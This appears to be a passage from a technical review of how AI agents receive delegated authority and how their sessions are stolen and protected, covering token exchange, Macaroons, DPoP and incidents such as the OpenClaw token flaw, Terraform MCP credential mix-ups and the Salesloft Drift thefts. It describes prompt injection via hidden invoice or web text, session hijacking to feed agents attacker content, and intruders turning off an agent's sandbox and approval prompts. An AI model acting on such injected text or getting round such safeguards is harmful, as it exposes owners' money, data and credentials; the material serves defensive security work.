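  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent@joinery.example" }
}
```

The subject is still the owner, and the outermost `act` identifies the invoice agent, which is now making the request. The payment agent is nested one level down, and any further exchange would push both agents a level deeper.

Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors in this history as information only. If the firm's enquiries agent asks the payment agent to pay a bill, for example, the bank might want to refuse because the request began with an agent so exposed to outsiders. RFC 8693 does not allow the bank to use the nested entry for that decision, so the firm would have to block the request before it reached the bank.

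The rule makes sense because the history is weak evidence. McGuinness points out that a server may copy earlier actors into a new token without having authenticated them itself. Ignoring the history prevents an agent from using a false one to gain access, but it also means the bank can't act on the history when it is true.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose stronger evidence of which agents acted. They observe that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for building, preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges, so each company has to invent its own. In the stricter versions of their scheme, every agent signs a proof of its step and each accepted step is linked to those before it, so an auditor could verify that a particular agent took part. Because a full chain can reveal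 which firms are working together, servers could choose to show a recipient the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent.

Both proposals are individual drafts, not standards. McGuinness's April version expired on 1 November 2026, and the June version by Prasad and colleagues is due to expire on 17 December. For now, a bank that receives a nested token from another organisation has to rely on a private agreement about what the inner entries mean.

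### Passing on less authority

The invoice agent needs only enough of the payment agent's authority to pay one bill. Attenuation means narrowing a permission each time one agent passes it to another, so that a mistake or attack further along the chain can do less harm.

Token exchange can achieve this if the invoice agent requests fewer scopes and the server grants only those. A central server can apply the same policy to every agent, but each handover then needs a request to that server, which takes time and fails if the server is unavailable. RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. This explains why South's OpenID paper can recommend token exchange for attenuation in centrally managed systems while Surapani and colleagues rate OAuth as providing none.

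A Macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. It uses the message authentication code, or MAC, that also protects payment orders. The bank computes *s*₀ = MAC(*k*, *id*) from a secret key *k* and a token identifier *id*. To restrict the token, a holder adds a condition *c*₁, called a caveat, and computes *s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, *c*₁). The holder passes on *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The next agent can add another caveat by computing *s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, *c*₂), but it cannot remove *c*₁, because that would require *s*₀, which is infeasible to compute from *s*₁.

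When a request arrives, the bank recomputes the chain from *k*. It accepts the request only if the final value matches and the request satisfies every caveat. For the timber invoice, a chain of three agents might work as follows:

| Agent | Value it receives | Caveat added before handover | What the bank will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | *s*₀ | None | Reading the account, and payments of up to $10,000 to anyone |
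| Invoice agent | *s*₁ | Timber supplier only, at most $1,840 per payment | Viewing payments to the timber supplier, and making them up to $1,840 |
| Status agent, which reports when a payment clears | *s*₂ | Read only | Viewing payments to the timber supplier |

If hidden text in a web page leads the status agent to try a $500 payment, the bank will refuse because of the "read only" caveat. The agent could add a caveat that permits payments of up to $50,000, but the bank would still refuse because the request must satisfy every caveat. If *A*₀ is the set of requests the bank originally allowed, and each caveat *c*ᵢ is the set of requests that satisfy it, then the authority left after *n* caveats is *A*₀ ∩ *c*₁ ∩ … ∩ *c*ₙ. Adding a caveat can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it.

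Biscuit tokens apply the same principle with public-key signatures, so services can check them without the bank's secret key. This makes Biscuits more suitable for a chain that crosses several companies. A holder narrows a Biscuit's authority by appending a block of rules written in Datalog, a logic language.

The mathematics prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but it doesn't make the agent pass on less. The payment agent could hand over *s*₀. Zhou and Zhang note that some recent systems use a model to select the scope for each task and cryptography to stop later agents from widening it. The cryptography can work perfectly even when the model chooses the scope badly.

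The invoice agent's limit also applies to each payment separately, so five payments of $1,840, totaling $9,200, would all satisfy the caveats. A caveat permitting a single payment would solve this, but only if the bank counts how often the token has been used, because a running count cannot be stored in the token. The bank also has to be able to interpret each caveat. "Timber supplier only" is useful if it corresponds to an account number in the bank's system, and a different bank might need different wording.

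### From plain language to enforceable rules

Owners rarely express limits in a form that a bank can check. The joinery owner is more likely to write "pay our usual suppliers, but nothing big without asking me." South and colleagues tried to connect such instructions to the login systems that services already use.

Their framework has three tokens. A user ID token, issued by an ordinary login provider, describes the user. An agent ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and known limitations. A new delegation token links the two. It contains references to them, such as their hashes, along with the agent's permitted scope and an expiry time. The user first logs in to the provider and registers the agent, though the agent's supplier could handle registration automatically in the background. The user then issues the delegation token, and a service can check all three tokens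 before giving the agent access.

The user signs the delegation token herself, whereas in RFC 8693 the authorization server issues the token that identifies both parties. Her signature is more direct evidence that she granted the authority, but she needs a signing key, which somebody has to keep safe. The paper also acknowledges that users may have to authorise the agent separately at each service, and that the login provider can see which services an agent visits and build a profile of its user.

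For the limits themselves, the paper distinguishes tasks from resources. "Draft a financial report" describes a task, and a list of the files that an agent may open describes resources. South and colleagues argue that enforcement should rest on resources, because ordinary software can check a file name or web address reliably, while a model may interpret "sensitive data" differently from one occasion to the next. Plain language remains the way in which the user expresses what she wants:

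1. The user writes that the agent may read and change the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders.
2. A language model looks up the actual resources and writes formal rules that allow the project's directories and deny the folder "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

After approval, the rules apply whatever the model later reads or misunderstands. An injected instruction to open "financials2023" will fail because the file system denies access.

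The weak point is the model's translation of instructions into rules. The model has to choose a figure for "big" in the joinery owner's instruction, and she has to notice if it chooses $20,000 where she meant $2,000. Forty rules about folders are harder to check than one number. South and colleagues acknowledge that users can miss subtle errors, and that an attacker might manipulate the model into writing rules broader than the user intended. Rules also become outdated. If the firm later creates a folder called "financials2024", a rule that denies only "financials2023" will not cover it. South and colleagues left tests of how reliably models translate instructions to future work, so they argue for the design without showing how often it would go wrong.

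The paper extends the same idea to pairs of agents. A project-management agent forwards a request for financial data to an accounting agent, with a description of the user's limits. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. The user can catch a mistake at this step, but if the first agent approves instead, one model is checking another, and the same text may mislead both.

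### One organisation and several

South's OpenID paper, published nine months after the framework, found that existing standards work well for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation while the user is present. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to look up a customer, update a project plan and search an internal knowledge base. All three systems trust the same login provider, the IT department sets the agent's scopes in one place, and OAuth 2.1 covers the connections.

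When an agent uses a tool through a Model Context Protocol server, the server often has to log in to another system to do the work. OAuth covered the agent's connection to the server, but as of October 2025 the protocol had not fully standardised the server's login to the other system, and developers often wrote custom code for it. The delegation chain can break at this second login, so that the other system receives only the server's name.

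Passing authority between organisations is harder because no single provider can vouch for everyone. The paper gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a client's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. The investment platform must verify authority that the client granted at the bank. Draft standards would let each organisation exchange the previous one's token for its own while preserving the client's identity, but the organisations must first agree to trust one another.

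Recursive delegation, in which agents engage other agents as they work, makes this harder. The last service in the chain needs to verify the whole path back to the person, and permissions need to narrow at every step, even if the first agent found the others only minutes earlier. The paper described Macaroons and Biscuits as promising for such networks but did not settle how a user could withdraw authority from a chain of tokens that agents had narrowed offline. The drafts from 2026 suggest that the problem remained open, and in September of that year Surapani and colleagues found that methods for reconstructing a chain generally failed at the boundary between organisations.

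An agent may need to keep working after its owner has logged off. The OpenID paper describes an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several weeks. An access token tied to the manager's login would expire on the first day. RFC 8693 allows a server to issue a refresh token for such cases, and the paper proposes giving the agent a durable identity of its own and a way to ask the right person for approval when it meets an exception. But a thief who obtains a durable credential can also use it for weeks.

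Even a well-chosen expiry time does not track whether a task is finished, so a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through. Zhou and Zhang add that a sub-agent can keep working after the agent that engaged it has changed its plan. If the joinery owner cancels the timber order at noon, an invoice agent whose token is valid until five may still pay for it.

The paper found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves several people at once. OAuth assumes that a program acts for one person with a subset of that person's permissions. In the paper's example, a chief financial officer adds an agent to a group chat to answer questions. The agent can read salary data because she can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the chat. A safe answer would use only information that every member may see. The agent would need to know who is in the chat and what each of them may read in every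 system it consults, and OAuth has no standard way to provide this information.

The joinery firm, with six staff and one shared chat, could encounter this problem. It could give the agent in the group chat a separate identity with access only to what everybody may know, and keep the owner's authority for her private chat. The firm can set this up with existing tools, but it is cruder than computing the intersection, and the group's agent will sometimes refuse questions it could safely have answered.

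### What an investigator can reconstruct

When an agent impersonates its owner, the bank's log records both under the owner's name. With the delegation token for the timber invoice, the bank can record that the payment agent acted for the owner, when it did so and under which scopes. If the payment agent handed the work to the invoice agent, the nested entry shows the handover. An investigator can then tell which agent to stop, whose authority it used and whether its permissions covered the payment.

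Many organisations cannot yet trace agents' actions to a human sponsor. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could do so across all their environments. The rest may record many valid logins but be unable to link some of them reliably to a person's request. A call made with such a login can be harder to spot than one from an unknown program because it passes every formal check.

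The tokens alone do not provide a good audit trail. The review recommends recording the original instruction, the delegation chain at the moment of each call, the call's inputs and outputs, and the rule that allowed or refused it. These records should be stored where the agent cannot alter them. Each new record can include a hash of the previous one, so that anyone who changes an old entry must also recompute every later entry. Keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the attacker's reach makes even this recomputation detectable. A complete log also contains private messages and account details, so the firm has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

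Signatures in the chain prove that somebody used particular keys, but not that the owner intended a particular payment, because she approved a general permission and a model later turned it into an account number and an amount. Suppose the $1,840 went to the wrong account. The tokens and the bank's log would be the same whether the owner had approved the new account number in the chat or the model had taken it from hidden text in the invoice. An investigator would need the runtime's copy of the chat and the invoice to tell which had happened. If both contained the wrong number, the copies would show only what the model had read before it produced the payment call, not which source it had followed.

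## How agent sessions are taken over

A thief who copies the joinery firm's payment token can send the bank his own order, and the bank will log it as the payment agent's. The delegation fields don't help, because the copy contains them too. The thief doesn't need to break any signature, because a service usually checks a party's identity once, at login, and afterwards relies on something that party holds.

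### Why possession is enough

HTTP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, treats each request separately. Asking for a password every time would be slow, so after a login the server typically creates a record, such as "joinery payment agent, logged in at 09:02", and returns a session identifier, a string that points to the record. The runtime attaches this string to every later request, and the server treats the request as coming from the party listed in the record. A thief who sends the same string is therefore treated as that party.

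A stolen bearer token works in much the same way. In both cases the thief gets a logged-in user's access without logging in, so a strong password or a code sent to the owner's phone won't stop him.

The original purpose of a session identifier is to keep conversations apart. A server with 200 open connections has to match each request and reply to the right connection. An identifier that works well for this may still be poor evidence of who sent the request. If a joinery firm numbers its jobs, a caller who quotes job 417 is probably ringing about that job, but the owner wouldn't refund the deposit just because the caller knew the number.

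Websites rely on session cookies in much this way, and it works tolerably well when developers protect the cookie like a password by making it random, encrypting it in transit and letting it expire. The design error is to treat the session identifier as proof of identity in one part of a system and as a harmless label in another, for example by copying it into logs.

The Model Context Protocol forbids using a session identifier as proof of identity but is less strict about how servers generate one. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes unique, cryptographically secure identifiers as a requirement, but security researcher Elliot Belt notes in *MCP Phantom Task Injection* that the specification uses the word "should", which in standards language allows exceptions.

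### The arithmetic of guessing

An attacker who doesn't have a session identifier can try to guess one. An identifier with *n* random bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the attacker makes *g* different guesses while *s* sessions are open, the chance of matching at least one open session is roughly *g* × *s* / 2ⁿ, as long as the result is small.

At a million guesses a second, a year allows about 3.15 × 10¹³ guesses. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, identifiers of 128 bits, so the chance of hitting a particular one within the year is about 9 in 10²⁶. Shorter identifiers do much worse:

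| Random bits | One open session, one year of guessing | 10,000 open sessions, one year of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Certain within 72 minutes | Certain, with a first hit after about half a second on average |
| 64 | About 1 in 585,000 | About 1 in 58 |
| 128 | About 9 in 10²⁶ | About 9 in 10²² |

These figures assume a million requests a second, which most servers would slow down or block, so guessing would usually take longer in practice. But they also assume that every value is equally likely. An identifier built from the time of day and a counter can be 128 bits long and still have only a few thousand plausible values. JFrog therefore recommends at least 128 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, from a cryptographically secure random generator.

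If a server gives someone else an identifier that an attacker previously held, the attacker already knows it and doesn't need to guess it, however long it is.

### Reused session numbers in oatpp-mcp

The flaw in oatpp-mcp, the library that used a memory pointer as its session identifier, was of this kind. The pointer was the address of a session's record in memory. When a session ends, the program releases that memory, and common memory managers often reuse its address for a new record. A later user could therefore receive an identifier that an attacker had already seen.

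With it, the attacker could send requests that the server processed as the victim's. The server sent its answers down the victim's open connection, so the main danger was that the attacker could choose what the victim's agent read. JFrog demonstrated this with a test server and a client for Anthropic's model Claude. When the user asked for an image-processing package, the client displayed one of the attacker's choice and dropped the genuine answer. A developer who installed that package would have run the attacker's code.

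The attack required network access to the server and an HTTP connection using server-sent events. Most clients also accept only replies with an expected event number, though JFrog found this a weak defence when the numbers are sequential. JFrog gave the flaw, CVE-2025-6515, a medium severity score of 6.8 out of 10.

Developers can fix this class of flaw by generating session identifiers at random, letting sessions expire, and having clients reject replies that don't match an unpredictable number the client generated. It is unclear whether oatpp-mcp users ever received such a fix. JFrog's October 2025 advisory gave no mitigation, and Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry, *PT-2025-42788*, has no information about a fixed version. JFrog describes its own demonstration but no real attack.

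### A random identifier that leaks

The attack that Belt describes works with any leaked session identifier, so good random numbers would not have stopped it. MCP sends the identifier in a header, a labelled line at the start of each HTTP request, and proxies and monitoring tools routinely record headers. A browser extension or another user of the same machine may also be able to read the identifier.

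Belt's attack combines two features of the protocol, tasks and elicitation. Tasks let a server run long jobs and hold their results, sometimes for hours. Elicitation lets a server ask the user for information during a job. In Belt's test, an intruder with a stolen identifier created a task in someone else's session. The task needed login details for an outside service, so the server asked the user for them, and the intruder could then collect the answer as part of the task's result.

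The request for login details came from the server the user had chosen, over the user's own connection. Checking the sender and the address, the usual advice about phishing, would not have helped because both were genuine. A user might have wondered why the server was requesting them, but an agent's owner is used to getting questions from jobs she started earlier.

Belt ran the test only on a server he had written for the purpose, with a simulated victim that approved every request. The test shows that the attack works against a server built this way, but not how many real servers are built like that or how often people would type in their passwords.

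Belt reported the attack to Anthropic, which originally developed MCP. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", saying that a vulnerable server would already be breaking the protocol's rules. Under those rules, servers must not collect sensitive data through elicitation forms, must tie a session to the client's identity, and must check who is entitled to a task's result. Belt calls Anthropic's position fair but still classifies the problem as a protocol design flaw and scores it 8.1 out of 10.

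Anthropic is right about servers that follow every rule. But MCP makes login optional for connections over HTTP, and a server without a login has no client identity to tie a session to. Belt finds that such servers are common in local development and internal tools. To follow the rule, their developers must first add a login, which they could easily miss because the requirements are scattered across the specification. Anthropic agreed that the requirements should be clearer and passed the report to the protocol's maintainers.

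The test involved no real product, so there was nothing to patch, and Belt reports no misuse. He advises developers to require a login wherever a server offers tasks or elicitation, and to use the session identifier only for routing.

### The OpenClaw gateway token

An attacker may be able to get the owner's own software to send him a token, without having to find one in a log. OpenClaw, the personal agent software formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, had a flaw that allowed this. Its central program, the gateway, connects the agent to messaging apps and tools. The owner manages the gateway through a web page, which stores a token in the browser so that she doesn't have to log in each time.

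The page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, immediately connected to that address and sent the token. A crafted link could therefore send the token to an attacker's server. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes each operation as safe in isolation. Combining them was dangerous because an outsider could choose the address.

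Attackers elsewhere could use a stolen token even when the gateway accepted connections only from programs on the owner's computer, as many owners had set it up to do. OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), the public advisory, explains that the owner's browser, which runs on the same computer, acts as a bridge to the gateway. depthfirst found that the gateway did not check which website had opened a connection, so a hostile page in the owner's browser could connect and use the stolen token.

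The token had administrator permissions, so an intruder who had it could read the owner's messages and any keys she had given the agent, and could run commands on the computer. OpenClaw had safeguards against dangerous commands, including a prompt for the owner's approval and an optional sandbox (an isolated environment that limited the damage the agent's commands could do). Its developers had designed these to contain a misbehaving agent, but an intruder with the owner's token could turn them off in the settings.

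Two groups found the flaw independently. Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, reports that his company Ethiack's automated AI tester found it on 26 January 2026, about an hour and forty minutes after starting. The maintainers fixed the code two days later, and version 2026.1.29 included the fix. The owner must now confirm a new gateway address before the page connects to it.

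A confirmation box is a modest defence because it works only if the owner recognises a wrong address. The update also could not retrieve tokens that had already leaked, and depthfirst advised owners to replace any that might be affected. In July, GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) described a related but narrower flaw, in which the software could send gateway credentials to an address the model supplied, but only if that address was on the same machine.

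On 3 February, five days after Ethiack published its findings, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a working demonstration existed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reproduces the entry, which lists no active attacks but is too early to rule out later ones. According to depthfirst, more than 100,000 developers were already using OpenClaw.

### One user's credentials under another's name

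In July 2026 HashiCorp disclosed a flaw in its Terraform MCP server that could give one user another's authority without anyone stealing anything. Companies use Terraform to build and change servers, networks and other cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, and the MCP server lets agents do this work. A company could run one copy of the server for many users, each of whom sent a personal Terraform token with every request.

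To save time, terraform-mcp-server stored a ready-made Terraform connection for each user, including the user's token, under the session identifier. In "stateless" mode, which handles each request independently, requests had no unique session identifiers. IBM's *terraform-mcp-server vulnerable to cross-tenant credential reuse in streamable-HTTP stateless mode* (2026) explains that the server therefore reused one customer's credentials for later requests from others, regardless of the credentials they supplied.

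Suppose an agent working for Alice makes the first request and one working for Bob makes the second. Bob's agent sends Bob's token, but the server uses Alice's existing connection. If Bob's agent asks to delete a test server, the request may delete one of Alice's. This can happen without Bob intending any harm, and Terraform's log would presumably record a valid request from Alice. An attacker needed no login or help from a victim to exploit the flaw, CVE-2026-16498, and HashiCorp gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

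The server's default mode had session identifiers and was not open to this mix-up, but it had a different flaw, CVE-2026-16496. This flaw is the clearest example in these cases of a session identifier being wrongly accepted as proof of identity. According to IBM's *terraform-mcp-server vulnerable to cross-user credential inheritance* (2026), the server looked up the stored connection by session identifier alone, without checking whether the token in the current request matched the one that had created the connection. Someone who obtained Alice's identifier could send it with his own token, and the server would carry out his request using hers.

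Each request came with a personal token that the server could have used to reject it, but the software ignored the token and relied on a number that only identified a conversation. Developers can fix this class of flaw by storing each connection under the authenticated user as well as the session, and comparing the tokens on every request.

*Multiple vulnerabilities impacting HashiCorp Terraform MCP Server* (2026), a HashiCorp bulletin circulated by the French incident-response team CERT-Renater, covers a third flaw that resembles the one in OpenClaw. The server held its own token, and requests to it could specify Terraform's address. It rejected an outsider's address in a header but accepted the same address in the link, and then sent its token to that address.

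Version 1.1.0 fixed all three flaws. For customers who couldn't upgrade immediately, IBM suggested either switching from stateless to default mode or limiting the server to a single trusted customer. Switching modes prevented the token mix-up but exposed the customer to the session-identifier flaw, so limiting the server to one customer was safer. A day later, HashiCorp (2026) announced that its MCP server for Consul, a product that helps programs find and connect to one another, could also mix up clients' tokens in stateless mode and send its own token to an outsider's address.

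IBM says an internal team found the cross-customer flaw, and neither of its bulletins mentions misuse. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16498* (2026) shows that the flaw was not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. This is only weak evidence that nobody exploited it, because a company whose logs attributed Bob's changes to Alice might not have noticed anything wrong.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

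The largest of these cases was a real criminal attack with hundreds of victims. Salesloft, a sales-software company, owned Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift recorded those conversations in each business's Salesforce account, which stores customer and support records. It connected through OAuth, so it held a token for each business.

According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the company's investigators traced the break-in to an intruder who had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a service that stores program code, from March to June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens from there.

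Between 8 and 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder then searched the data for further credentials, including passwords and access keys for cloud services. The intruder relied on valid tokens that Salesforce customers had approved for Drift, not on a flaw in Salesforce itself. Larsen, a Google analyst, told The Record that he knew of at least 700 victims.

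Cloudflare was one of them. The intruder first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several hours over the following days counting records, studying how the support team worked and checking how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then tried to hide the export by deleting the job that produced it. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs and published a detailed timeline.

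Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances* (2025) confirms that this ended the intruder's access through Drift. That makes the attack a session hijack rather than a prompt injection, by the test for incident reports described earlier. The intruder used the chatbot's tokens directly and never had to trick the chatbot.

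Cancelling the tokens could not recover the data that had already been stolen. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export, and then searched the stolen text for secrets that customers had pasted into their support requests. It found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. On 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder had tested a Cloudflare customer's token, which was invalid. The source of that token is unknown, but the intruder may already have been searching similar data stolen from another company.

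The first response also covered too few services. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

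The FBI's notice describes a second group, whose members telephoned employees, posed as technical support and persuaded them to approve a malicious application on Salesforce's own consent page. Salesforce then issued the criminals a genuine token, so a business could lose control of an account this way even if it guarded its stored tokens carefully. Resetting the employee's password did not cancel the token, and the criminals' activity looked like that of a trusted integration.

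### What an agent adds

An agent can work for days with nobody watching, or for weeks in the case of the onboarding agent in South's OpenID paper, and its owner may have no reason to check the session until the work is due. A person who logs in to a bank, by contrast, usually leaves after a few minutes and may notice a payment she didn't make.

Unusual behaviour is also harder to recognise in an agent than in a person. A bank might find it suspicious if the joinery owner logged in at four in the morning from a data centre and requested 300 records in a minute, but an agent could do all of that on an ordinary night. The intruder at Cloudflare connected from addresses at two cloud-hosting companies, where legitimate business software also runs. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), says attacks with legitimate tokens often go undetected because the attacker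 stays within the access already given to the user. An attacker can do more within those limits when an agent has broad permissions.

Agents also tend to collect credentials. The joinery firm's agent needs access to its mail, calendar, accounts and bank, and the simplest arrangement is to store all the access tokens together. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found that OpenClaw, then called MoltBot, kept credentials and API keys unencrypted in a single folder. An intruder on the machine could take over several connected accounts without finding any flaw in the agent software, and credentials the owner thought she had deleted could remain in backup files.

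Drift concentrated credentials on a larger scale. Krebs on Security reports that the stolen tokens covered hundreds of online services, including Slack, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and OpenAI. Each business had chosen separately to connect Drift, and one break-in exposed them all. Conventional software that links many services has the same problem. Agents make it more common, because a business owner with six staff may now hold as many credentials as only an IT department would have held before.

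An intruder who takes over an agent's session can have the agent do the work by writing to it in plain English, whereas someone who steals an ordinary token has to learn how the service works, as the intruder at Cloudflare did over several days. The last step in Branquinho's demonstration was to message the OpenClaw agent, which already had the tools, the credentials and the owner's trust, and "ask them politely" to run commands.

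At the joinery firm, an intruder in the owner's chat session could ask the agent which suppliers the firm owes, how the owner usually words her payment orders and whether anyone checks the account at weekends. The agent could find the answers in her mail within a minute, and the intruder could then send a payment order in her style. The runtime would apply the owner's limits, not the bookkeeper's, so the only remaining limit would be the bank's $10,000 ceiling on each payment.

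## How sessions are protected and cut off

A stolen bearer token works because the service requires nothing else. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key held by its rightful user, so a thief who finds the token in a log or a database cannot use it without also getting the key. If a service accepts only bearer tokens, the owner has to rely on short lifetimes and a quick way to cancel tokens.

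### Tokens tied to a private key

One standard for such tokens is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define for OAuth as RFC 9449. If the joinery firm's bank supported it, paying the timber invoice would involve five steps:

1. The runtime generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It asks the bank's authorization server for a token and attaches a proof, a short statement signed with the private key. The proof includes the public key.
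3. The server verifies the signature and issues a token that contains a hash of the public key.
4. For each later request, the runtime signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The bank checks both and pays only if they are valid and belong together.

The main part of the proof for the payment request might look like this:

```
{
  "jti": "e7Qp2xK9vT4mLw0a",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
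  "iat": 1796119200,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The `jti` field is a unique identifier, `htm` and `htu` are the method and address of the request, and `iat` is the time of signing, here 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026.

Fett and colleagues require twelve checks. Six concern the proof's form, such as whether it uses an accepted signature algorithm and doesn't contain the private key. In the other six, the bank verifies the signature, compares the method and address with the actual request, and confirms that the proof is recent and contains any nonce the bank has supplied. It also hashes the token and compares the result with `ath`, and checks that the public key in the proof matches the hash in the token.

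A thief who has only the token fails the last of these checks. He can generate his own key pair and sign a well-formed proof, but his public key won't match the hash in the token, and he can't change the token without invalidating the issuer's signature.

An attacker who has stolen the agent's token can do more if he has also captured one of the agent's proofs, perhaps from a log that records every header. The proof works only for the same method and address, and only for a short time, but it doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount and the account number. Within that time he could attach the token and proof to a payment order of his own, unless the bank records each proof's identifier (`jti`) and refuses repeats. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the integrity of the message.

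DPoP shows that the sender holds a certain key, but it doesn't identify the sender. It would not have stopped the criminals who talked employees into approving a malicious Salesforce application, because the tokens they received would have been tied to the criminals' own key. DPoP also protects a token only if the service checks the proof. A service that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a DPoP token that arrives without a proof, but one that supports only bearer tokens will probably accept the token and ignore the field that ties it to a key.

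Adoption of DPoP is uneven. According to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), the protocol behind the social network Bluesky requires DPoP, while FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts either DPoP or certificate-bound tokens.

### Certificates and browser sessions

A certificate-bound token is tied to the certificate the agent presents in mutual TLS. The authorization server puts a hash of the certificate into the token, and the bank checks that hash against the certificate on the current connection. The agent needs no separate proof for each request, and the connection also protects the request body.

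The method works well between servers, unless a proxy presents its own certificate in place of the agent's. Fett and colleagues add that browsers handle client certificates poorly, which was one reason for designing DPoP. SPIRE replaces an agent's certificate about every hour, and a token tied to the old certificate won't work with the new one, so the runtime has to obtain a new token each time.

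The owner's login needs protection for the same reason as the agent's. If she manages the agent through a web page, a thief who copies her browser's session cookie can give the agent orders. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, describes Chrome's defense against cookie theft. The browser creates a key pair for the session and, on Windows, keeps the private key in the computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that can sign data without releasing the key. The website issues a short-lived cookie, and the browser must prove it still has the key before it gets the next one.

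| Method | When the client proves it has the key | What a thief can do with the token or cookie alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | At every request | Nothing, at a service that checks the proof |
| Certificate-bound token | At every new connection | Nothing, at a service that compares the certificate |
| Device-bound browser session | Each time the short-lived cookie runs out | Use the cookie until it runs out |

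Google released the feature to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026 (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Google made it the default for users of Google Workspace, its office software (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026).

Websites can weaken device binding through their own settings. Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that when the chip is busy or the site's renewal address is unreachable, Chrome sends a long-lived cookie if the site has kept one. If the site grants full access based on that cookie alone, a thief who steals it gets full access too. Device-bound cookies also don't protect the access tokens in the runtime's own files, so the joinery owner would need both kinds of protection.

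### What a short lifetime achieves

Suppose a token lasts for a time *L* and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment in that time. On average, the thief has *L*/2 left to use it, and the chance of having at least *t* left is 1 − *t*/*L*. The table uses three minutes for *t*, roughly how long the Drift intruder took to copy Cloudflare's support cases. It also shows the number of renewals during a three-week task, such as setting up a new employee.

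| Token lifetime | Average time left after theft | Chance of at least 3 minutes | Renewals in 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 40% | About 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 95% | About 500 |
| 30 days | 15 days | Over 99.9% | None |

Limiting tokens to one hour is therefore a good defence against a thief who needs several days to learn how a service works, as the Drift intruder did at Cloudflare, but a weak one against a thief who has a script ready. The protection also depends on when the thief gets the token. Most tokens in last month's logs will have expired, but a thief who intercepts each token as the server issues it gets nearly the full hour every time.

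Access tokens typically last 15 minutes to an hour, according to Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents. Even with one-hour tokens, an owner would have to log in about 500 times to keep an agent running for three weeks. Hardly any owner would do that, so the runtime usually gets a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be used to obtain new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can keep obtaining them too, which removes the benefit of the access token's short lifetime.

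Rotating refresh tokens limits the damage from a stolen one. Each time the runtime uses its refresh token, the server cancels it and issues a replacement. Suppose a thief copies a refresh token at 10:05 and uses it at once, receiving the replacement. At 11:00 the runtime presents the cancelled original, so two parties must have had it. The server can't identify the thief, so it cancels the replacement too, and the owner has to log in again. If the runtime renews first, the thief's attempt to use the old token triggers the same cancellation.

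The alarm depends on the real agent being active. If the joinery firm switches its agent off on Friday evening, a thief who copied the refresh token that afternoon can renew his access all weekend. A network fault can also cause a false alarm if the server's reply gets lost and the runtime tries the old token again.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) require refresh tokens to be rotated for public clients, which are programs, such as desktop applications, that have no secret of their own for logging in to the authorization server. They recommend short lifetimes for access tokens but don't require them. The protocol hasn't adopted sender-constrained tokens as its normal method. Under its *Authorization* specification (2026), the client still sends a bearer token with every HTTP request. *EPOP* (2026), a July draft, proposes key-bound tokens for the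 Model Context Protocol and several other systems, but it is an individual proposal to the IETF.

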